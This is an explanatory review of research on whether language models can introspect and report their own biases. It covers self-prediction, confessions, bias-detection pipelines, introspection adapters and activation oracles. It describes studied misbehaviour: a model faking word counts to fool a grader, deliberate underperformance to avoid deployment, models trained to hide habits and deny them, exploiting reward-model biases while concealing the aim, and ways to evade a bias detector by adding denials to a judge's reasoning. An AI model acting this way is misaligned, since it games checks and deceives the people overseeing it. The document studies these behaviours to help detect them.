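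Without fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, to predict Llama's behaviour from the same kind and number of examples. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was correct about itself 49.4% of the time and Llama was correct about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap between predicting oneself and predicting the other model.

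The advantage disappeared when the behaviour being predicted was a distortion. The researchers trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama's tendency to give in was predictable, but GPT-4o learned to predict it just as well. The models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

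Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by *self-simulation*, internally working out that they would answer "bear" and then reading off the "e". This would explain the failure on long outputs, which a model cannot work out before it starts writing. It would also limit what the method can reveal, because simulating a verdict doesn't identify its cause. A judge could correctly predict that it will choose the longer of two answers without any information about whether length is the reason.

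### Detecting a planted state

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested access to internal states more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He used *concept injection*, in which the experimenter steers a model's activations towards a concept, then asks whether the model notices the intervention. Claude models sometimes noticed it, and they could not have got the answer from the prompt, which was the same with or without the injection.

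Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that Lindsey's trials don't show what the models detected. The model's state was unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations, so a model that could only detect an unusual state would have scored as well as one that could detect an intervention.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any direct change to its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials, even when the instructions explained the difference. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders can't alter those models internally. They also cite work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models detected an injection but could not identify the concept.

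Detecting something unusual would not help much with a distorted judgement, because a judge that always favours longer answers is in its normal state when it does so.

### When the outsider is almost the same model

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their data, design and training, so Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o is less similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing 21 open models of varying similarity, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

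The study used pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other isn't, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so the researchers could measure its preference directly:

D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated its reported preference, M, from the probabilities of its two possible replies. If model A can introspect, its M should match its own D more closely than it matches model B's D, even when the two models are nearly identical.

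Song and colleagues found that the match between model A's reports and model B's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, with no extra advantage when A and B were the same model. The models usually picked the grammatical sentence by either measure, so they had understood the question. But item by item, a model's reports and its probabilities agreed only slightly more than chance, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

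These results mean that when a model predicts its own behaviour better than a very different model does, this is weak evidence of introspection. They are consistent with the results of Binder and colleagues, whose models needed training before they could predict themselves.

The outsider can also be much simpler than a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, which gave models short descriptions of good and bad conduct with labels computed from the models' own activations. The models learned to predict the labels of new descriptions, but a small classifier given only the input words, before the network had processed them, did at least as well. The models' success therefore need not reflect access to their activations. When Singh and colleagues built labels unrelated to the descriptions' meaning, the models did little better than always choosing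 the more common label.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences that nobody could guess, then asked the models to describe those preferences. This is the closest experiment to asking a judge what influenced its verdict.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. The options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. If oᵢ is an option's value on attribute i, rescaled to a common range, and wᵢ is the weight, the decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

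score = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅.

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −80 and natural light a weight of 40, and two flats are alike in every other way. The first has values of 0.9 for height and 0.8 for light, which contribute −72 + 32 = −40. The second has values of 0.2 and 0.3, which contribute −16 + 12 = −4. Macbeth chooses the second flat because its total is higher, even though it is darker and has a lower ceiling.

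Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The training data contained the options and the choices but not the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each decision-maker, from which the researchers estimated the weights each model was using. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked.

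In separate conversations, the models then considered a choice for each decision-maker and reported only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They could not see their earlier choices and did not state a new one, so they had no decisions to infer the weights from. The researchers averaged ten reports per decision-maker.

The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the choices.

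| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted weights** | | |
| Original model, with no training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| **Weights the model already had** | | |
| Before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| After training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

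The first row is the outsider's guess. The original models had the same common sense as the trained ones, but their reports were almost unrelated to the planted weights. The trained models therefore did not get their answers from general beliefs about what people want in a flat.

A correlation of 0.5 means that the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the weights, which is useful but far from complete. Training the models to report their weights raised that share to over half. The researchers showed the models the correct weights for 50 decision-makers, tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. No training example stated the weights being tested, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The highest correlation anyone has found in people on a similar task is about 0.8.

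The last two rows cover 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had received no training. The models chose by the preferences they already associated with such characters, and training on reports also made them better at describing those preferences. This is encouraging, because the distortions that matter in a judge are ones that nobody planted on purpose. But the control is weaker here. A model's existing preferences often follow common sense, so an outsider could often guess them. Training could have improved the reports by teaching the models to express common sense as numbers, and the study did not compare the reports with another model's guesses.

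### Why preference weights matter for distortion

This test measures whether a model can report how much each consideration counts in its evaluations, whereas most tests of self-knowledge measure whether it can predict what it will do. Users of a distorted judge need the first kind of self-knowledge. A judge that overrates length in effect gives length a positive weight when the weight should be zero. If the judge could report that weight accurately, a developer could find the bias by asking it.

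The experiment was easier than that in some ways. The question named all five attributes, whereas a judge would have to identify influences such as length, a citation or the order of the answers without prompting. The planted weights were also legitimate preferences of a fictional character, so the model had no reason to treat them as faults. A judge has usually been told to ignore length and may report that it did. An experiment could close part of this gap by planting a weight on the order of the options, telling the model that order is irrelevant, and checking whether it still reports the weight.

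### Does the model consult the weight or recall a fact?

An accurate report could still be produced without introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices might separately make the model choose low ceilings and make it likely to write that Macbeth dislikes high ones. When asked, the model could recall this dislike as it would any other fact about Macbeth, without using whatever drives the choice.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and two of them, Morris and Plunkett, develop the point in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025). *Causal bypassing* occurs when an experimenter's intervention produces both an internal state and an accurate report of it, but the report doesn't depend on the state. Morris and Plunkett know of only one experiment that effectively rules this out, concept injection.

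A stored description of a preference can go out of date when later training changes the preference, and a report based on it would then be wrong. A bias may also have no stored description at all. For example, training on a flawed reward might teach a judge to favour long answers without teaching it a description of that preference.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference inside the network. They repeated the preference training on Qwen3 models of several sizes, changing only *adapters*, which are small sets of weights added to the fixed original network. None of the training examples contained reports.

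The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to act on the planted preferences long before it could report them accurately. At training step 1,000, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models also learned to choose well but never learned to report the preferences well, and the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

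The change in the 32B model coincided with a shift in where it stored the preferences. When the researchers removed the adapters layer by layer, they found the preferences five or six layers closer to the input in the later copy than in the earlier one. They also trained versions of the 14B model in which only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers could change. Those versions gave much more accurate reports than versions in which later layers could change. Atkinson and colleagues propose that a preference has to be stored early enough for the network to use it with its existing machinery for putting things into words.

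They then tested whether choosing and reporting rely on the same parts of the network. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on a new character's choices. One adapter in each pair was attached to the early copy of the model and gave inaccurate reports, and the other was attached to the late copy and gave accurate ones. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets of estimates. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't.

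They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task came back. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. Choice and report therefore probably share a cause, at least for the accurate reporters as a group, which weakens the objection that training produces the two separately.

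It doesn't remove the objection entirely, because the model might use one stored preference for both tasks without observing its own decision as it makes it. Singh and colleagues would not count this as introspection, because they require the network to represent its own states as such, not just use them. But the weaker kind of access may be enough for correcting a distortion. If a judge's report came from the same stored preference that tilted its verdicts, the report would be informative even without self-observation.

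The measure is also too imprecise to certify any single model, because the two groups overlap and some accurate reporters had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these could be "correct confabulators", models whose descriptions happen to be right but don't draw on what drives their choices. All the preferences were simple weighted sums, and the main tests used one model family.

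### Asking can change the answer

Preference weights last from one conversation to the next, but asking a model about a passing state, such as its current confidence or frustration, may change that state.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each in 100 conversations of ten turns. After each turn, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, for instance of how happy it was, then removed the question and continued as if they had not asked it. They compared the ratings with *probes*, directions in the model's activations that track happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness in its writing.

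The ratings mostly did not track the model's state before the question. Even where the ratings and the earlier probe readings were positively and significantly related, the readings explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings on average. A reading taken just as the model began its answer explained 13.6%. The question shifted the probe reading by a median of about three standard deviations from its value when the conversation continued without it. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the reading just as much, so the emotional subject did not cause the shift.

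The ratings did depend on the activations to some extent. Steering a model along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But this dependence usually wasn't specific to the state being rated. The rating was more closely related to the probe for that state than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Larger models did no better on this measure.

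The later probe reading may partly reflect the number the model is about to give, because it comes from the same processing step that produces the rating. The researchers also used only one wording for each question and ran compressed versions of the models. Still, the result is a reason for caution when asking a judge to rate how much a citation swayed it, since the rating may describe the judge's state when it reads the question rather than its state during the verdict, which is the one that matters.

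### Training models to predict themselves

A developer may not care whether a model's report about itself involves introspection, as long as it is right. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) take this view in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They use *self-modelling* to mean correctly answering questions about one's own behaviour, by whatever means.

In one of their tasks, a version of the counterfactual test, the model gets a prompt and an edited version and predicts whether the edit would change its answer. The researchers then run both versions several times to check the prediction. In one example, they added a misleading statement to a simple maths problem. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 instead of the usual 623 in 9 out of 10 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10. Both models had predicted that their answers would not change.

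In another task, the model predicts how often some feature will appear in its output. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its solution to a programming problem would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did. It explained that this was the most common way to solve the problem, so it had apparently reasoned about what programmers do rather than what it does.

Raw accuracy can be misleading on such tasks. A model whose answers change after only 5% of edits could be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore score *skill*, the improvement over a simple rule like this. Current models had some skill on most tasks but were far from perfect, and the most capable models overall were not always the best at predicting themselves.

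To improve this skill, the researchers edited questions from about 100 public datasets and recorded whether each edit changed the target model's answer. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions of these results with 1 point and a readable format with another 0.5. Training on a mixture of tasks raised average skill in all three models tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). Training on one kind of question often helped with others, though unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer reliably.

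The researchers also tested how well trained models predicted one another, as Binder and colleagues had done. If training had improved access to a model's own processes, each model should have been the best predictor of itself. But Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Comparing Qwen with GPT-OSS did show an advantage for self-prediction on one task, so the evidence is mixed, but general ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whether a model was predicting itself. Most of what the models learned was probably how language models behave in general.

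That knowledge can still be useful. A judge that correctly predicts its verdict would change without the citation has pointed to a likely distortion, whatever the prediction is based on. But a developer could get the same prediction from a different model, or remove the citation and check whether the verdict changes. In the researchers' early trials, self-reports gave people useful hypotheses when they tested models or improved prompts, though the effects were small.

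### Confessions

A model may also have information about its conduct but an incentive not to disclose it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an answer that admits to a shortcut is likely to score lower than one that hides it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the incentive to score well from the incentive to be honest about conduct.

After answering, the model receives a request for a *confession*, a report that lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Neither the confession nor its score affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps whatever reward it gained by cheating and earns more by admitting it.

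In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model doesn't count the words reliably, but it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which makes the letter look correct to a careless grader. It reports in its confession that it failed to meet the requirement.

The model that grades confessions might accept a dishonest one. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honest confessions should still earn more reward, because admitting a fault is easier than hiding it convincingly. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. The model does better by using the trick, and it can then show the grader exactly how the trick works. If the grader would accept a denial half the time, and accepts the admission more often than that,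 the admission earns more reward.

OpenAI tested this by training a model on tasks like the letter, with a deliberately weak grader for both its main answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its failures.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over the evaluations, the model failed to comply and then did not confess 4.4% of the time. That is a share of all answers, including those in which the model complied, so the share of failures that went unconfessed must be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model had failed on half of the answers, and 22% if it had failed on a fifth of them. The figure also doesn't directly measure ordinary use, where failures should be rarer.

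These are OpenAI's results on its own model, and the company calls the work a proof of concept. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say outright that it had failed and less likely to express uncertainty. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

### What an honest model can leave out

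Confessions are better suited to revealing what a model did than why it did it. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, a model learns that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that training seemed to make confessions worse on this test. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit.

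They also gave confessions to a *monitor*, a model that checks another model's behaviour, and tested whether it could detect when a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Confessions follow a fixed structure, so they may omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

It is also unclear whether confessions draw on any access the model has to its own processing. The confessing model can use the activations from its earlier answer, which an outside reader of the transcript can't, and Barak and colleagues hope that this makes its confessions more accurate. They have not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers would be just as informative here.

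The main limit is that a model cannot confess a distortion it doesn't recognise. Almost all the unconfessed failures OpenAI examined came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. The training rewards a well-supported account of what the model believes it did, without using a record of what it really did, so a sincere but mistaken account can be rewarded as highly as an accurate one.

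A biased judge is likely to make that kind of mistake. Like the critic in Yin and colleagues' authority test, it could recognise a fake citation and still report in good faith that its verdict was unbiased. Rewarding honesty removes a motive to hide bias, but it gives the judge no new evidence about an *unverbalised bias*, one that changes its verdicts but rarely appears in its reasoning.

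## How can a judgement be checked when the model cannot report it?

A developer can check whether an applicant's religion affects a model's loan decisions without asking the model, by changing only the religion and seeing whether the decision changes. But somebody has to think of testing for religion before running this counterfactual test. Researchers have also built tools that turn a model's activations into words. These tools can suggest influences that nobody thought of, though their descriptions are often wrong.

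### An automated search for unverbalised biases

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated such tests to find unverbalised biases in a model's yes-or-no decisions. Their pipeline uses only the model's text, so it also works on closed commercial models. It has five steps:

1. Software sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. Another language model reads these 30 inputs, without seeing the tested model's answers, and proposes factors that might sway a decision.
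2. The tested model decides on the original inputs. If its reasoning cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of responses, the pipeline drops that factor, because the model is already open about it.
3. For each remaining factor, a language model rewrites every input twice, once to strengthen the factor and once to weaken or remove it. A judge model rejects factors whose rewrites change something else as well.
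4. The tested model decides on both versions. A statistical test compares the pairs where only the first version succeeded with the pairs where only the second did.
5. A language model searches the reasoning in these flipped pairs. If more than 30% of them cite the factor, the pipeline drops it.

Step 4 uses McNemar's test. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the first version, and c the number in which it accepts only the second. The test statistic is

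(b − c)² / (b + c).

Random inconsistency, which JudgeBiasBench's bias sensitivity rate leaves in, makes b and c about equal and so keeps this statistic small.

Testing many factors at once can also produce false positives. If a developer tests 50 irrelevant factors and accepts any result with at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, two or three will pass. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the 5% by the number of factors, so each of the 50 would have to meet a 0.1% threshold. They also test in stages on growing samples, demand stronger evidence in the early stages, and abandon factors that have almost no chance of passing. Stopping early saves about a third of the model calls.

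### One sentence about religion

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion, over 2,500 applications. In the published example, Claude rejected one version of an application and approved another that differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. The rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the approval said good credit outweighed the same ratio. Claude's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed between versions.

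The counts below are invented to show how the test handles an effect of this size.

| | Approved with majority religion | Rejected with majority religion |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved with minority religion** | 1,300 | 224 |
| **Rejected with minority religion** | 131 | 845 |

The model approves 1,524 applications with the minority religion and 1,431 with the majority religion, a difference of 93, or 3.7% of 2,500. McNemar's test ignores the 2,145 pairs with matching decisions. For the rest it gives

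(224 − 131)² / (224 + 131) = 8,649 / 355 ≈ 24.4.

If religion had no effect, a result this large would occur less than once in a million tries. At a citation rate of 12.4%, about 44 of the 355 flipped pairs would mention religion as a reason.

The same difference of 93 would be weaker evidence if the model were less consistent. With 1,093 flips one way and 1,000 the other, the statistic would be only 4.1. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 4% of the time, which is too often to be convincing when the developer is testing dozens of factors.

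The invented counts also show why a single flipped pair is weak evidence that religion changed that decision. If random inconsistency caused all 131 flips towards the majority religion, it would also have caused about 131 of the 224 flips in the other direction, leaving only 93 due to religion. More than half of the applicants who did better with the minority religion would then have done so by chance. The pipeline collects one response to each version of an application, so it can show that religion affects Claude's decisions overall but not that it decided a particular application. To show that, a developer would have to run both versions many times.

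### Findings across three tasks

Arcuschin and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The table shows the influences that passed the test but did not often appear in the models' reasoning.

| Task | Inputs | Favoured | Models affected | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to interview | 1,336 | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
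| | | Black candidates | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| | | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Approving loans | 2,500 | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| | | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| | | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| | | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| | | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| | | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

All the gender effects favoured women, and all the effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. In hiring, Karvonen and Marks had already found biases in the same directions by hand, before they edited gender and race out of the models' activations. The preferences for Spanish, proficient English and formal writing were new.

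About a third of the detected effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but the main findings seem stable. The researchers ran the loan task on the smaller Gemma five times with different random seeds and found the gender effect every time and the English proficiency effect four times. They also instructed the larger Gemma to favour or penalise certain factors and hide that it was doing so. The pipeline detected 34 of these 40 planted biases and got the direction of each detected bias right. In another 40 cases, they told Gemma to state the bias openly, and the pipeline correctly dropped them all.

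### Biases that the pipeline misses

The pipeline tests only the factors that a model proposes. Developers can add their own, but they may miss the same ones the model missed. The pipeline also looks only for an overall shift in one direction. If a formal tone helped with large loans and hurt equally often with small ones, b and c would be about equal and the factor would look harmless.

Rewrites can change more than intended. One set changes the name Neil to Neila to signal gender, but Neila is also a much rarer name. The published loan example gives a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia, and the model might react to the unusual combination as well as to the religion. The quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for problems of this kind. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings in 80% of cases, so some flawed rewrites probably got through.

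The search of the reasoning counts any mention that bears on the decision, even a denial, which is a more serious flaw for anyone worried about suppression. Grok often noted an applicant's background and then called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background shifted its decision anyway, the pipeline would still drop the factor as openly stated. A developer could therefore train a judge to add "I have disregarded religion" to its reasoning, and the pipeline would stop flagging religion as an unverbalised bias even if every decision stayed the same. Checking the McNemar result before applying the filter would prevent this. The search can also miss a proxy, as when a model praises an activity associated with one group instead of naming the group.

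**An influence the pipeline detects may be justified.** Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave it to the user to decide whether it is justified. A lender might have good reason to care whether a borrower can read the contract, but it is harder to see why a formal tone should count. The job description in the hiring task included no language requirement, so QwQ's preference for Spanish speakers looks like a distortion. A follow-up test suggested that the preference came partly from ethnic or cultural associations, not just from valuing a second language.

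The same approach could work on judges that score answers, using the score instead of the yes-or-no decision. Arcuschin and colleagues point to parallel work by Lai and colleagues, which starts from known judge biases such as length and position. Lai's team has a model insert these biases into answers, then uses the judge's failures to find related biases.

### Introspection adapters

A habit may show up too rarely, or under conditions too specific, for anyone to think of the right test. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe such habits themselves, using an *introspection adapter*, a small set of added weights that makes a model report what it has learned to do.

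The researchers made several hundred versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each fine-tuned to have a known habit. One always buys the cheapest home, for example, and another plays down fire risks. They then attached the same adapter to each version in turn and trained it until each version described its own habit when asked. The right answer depends on the version, so the adapter can't succeed by learning one description. A final round of direct preference optimisation trained it to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

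The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and are trained to deny them. An investigating agent questions each model, makes ten guesses about what it is hiding, and succeeds if any is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier than asking for a single diagnosis.

Another test concerned distorted evaluations directly. It used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, while hiding its reason. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. It never reported trying to score well with a reward model, although this aim connected the behaviours.

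The adapter's main failure is that it often describes one of the habits used in training when the model has none of them. When the researchers looked for deliberate underperformance in two models trained to hide it, 33.0% of the reports mentioned something like it, compared with 15.8% of reports from models without that habit. A report from the adapter therefore justifies running a test but doesn't establish that the model has the habit.

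The adapter is also better at reporting what fine-tuning has added than what was there already. It reported two habits 22 to 26% of the time when the researchers added them after training the adapter, but 8 to 10% of the time when the original model already had them. A judge's preference for long answers may well come from its general training, which would make it harder for the adapter to report.

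### Activation oracles

The adapter still relies on the tested model to describe itself. An *activation oracle* is a separate copy of the model, trained to answer questions about the tested model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with placeholder words followed by a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" Near the start of its processing, they add the tested model's activations at the placeholders. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v the activation from the tested model, the new value is

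h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by ‖h‖ preserves the direction of v, which carries the information, and gives it a length the oracle can process. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the oracle receives v scaled to a fifth of its original length.

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions the tested model was following, answering yes-or-no questions about the text that model was reading, and predicting the words just before or after the point where the researchers took the activations. The answers are already known, so no one has to know in advance what an activation means.

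Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that had learned a secret. In one game, a model gives hints about a word such as "moon" but has learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models, so it did generalise, but it was still wrong about four times out of five.

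An unreliable oracle would be more useful if its confidence showed when to trust it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on the same game with four oracles, which were right on 17 to 65% of the samples. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal of whether it was right. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence for both a correct and an incorrect answer. That oracle's stated confidence was higher on average when its answer was wrong.

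It worked much better to ask the question 20 times and count how often the most common answer came back. In that example, this gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. Making the oracle choose from a list of the 20 possible words worked best, and more than doubled accuracy for some oracles. A developer could do the same for a judge by listing length, order, tone and citations as possible influences. But somebody has to name those candidates, which was also the weakness of the behavioural pipeline.

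### Blind spots for particular concepts

An oracle can also learn not to mention what a developer is looking for. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, including "leaf" and "moon". They trained oracles on the activations of these versions, expecting the oracle trained on the "leaf" model to specialise in reading that model.

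Oracles became worse at naming a hidden word when they were trained on a model that was hiding one. In the clearest condition, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word only 35%. A simple classifier could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had learned not to put it into words. The effect was much smaller when the tested models had learned to refuse to discuss the secret, which was a harder condition for every oracle.

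A likely reason is that "leaf" was present in all of that oracle's training examples, so it never helped to tell one answer from another. An oracle trained on a judge that always prefers long answers could miss that preference for the same reason. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test evaluative biases, but their results suggest using an oracle trained on the judge's original model and checking it on a deliberately planted bias.

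### Natural language autoencoders

Unlike an oracle, a *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the tested model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation, ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for text that lets the reconstructor recover h, while the reconstructor learns to recover it more accurately. Both copies are first trained on Claude's summaries of what a model might be processing at that point in a text. Without this preparation, some runs produced garbled text.

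The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their remaining squared error was 20 to 40% of what a constant guess would give.

The most useful descriptions of the model's activations led to checks that did not depend on the autoencoder. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the user's native language were Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Training on this data had led the model to guess a user's native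 language from irrelevant cues.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the reconstructor to test a description. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind, so the description had captured something that influenced the choice. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

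In another test, an agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden aim of exploiting reward-model biases. With the autoencoder, the agent could discover that aim without seeing any of the training data, but it did not find significantly more of the individual behaviours. The introspection adapter did roughly the opposite on a Llama version of the model, revealing behaviours but not the aim behind them. A developer auditing a judge might therefore learn more by using both.

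### Descriptions that identify an activation without being true

The autoencoder's reward does not require a description to be true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model was reading. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

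Given only the same descriptions, another model picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Both results make sense if a description serves to locate the activation. "Ellzell" is the wrong name, but it sounds enough like the right one to help the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.

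*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports earlier evidence for this from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions matched the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at identifying the kind of text the activations came from.

More training may not make the autoencoders' descriptions more truthful. Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, using different measures, had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant on Claude models. Lek and colleagues also tried a training method that rewards a description for narrowing down a whole range of possible activations. This slowed the growth of unsupported claims but does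 not guarantee that the claims are true.

These error rates concern claims about the text, the only ones researchers can check directly. A claim may lack support in the text and still describe the model correctly. In the language-switching case, "The user is Russian" would count as unsupported, although the model seems to have inferred it. A description can also match the text but get the model's processing wrong.

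Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for broad themes, and trust a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring words of the text. For text about Korean history, the descriptions usually got the theme right but often named the wrong sources. The researchers also treat the frequency of a theme as a relative measure. Descriptions suggesting that Opus suspected a test became rarer, as expected, when the test was made more realistic, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model was 20% sure. Compute also limits the method, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

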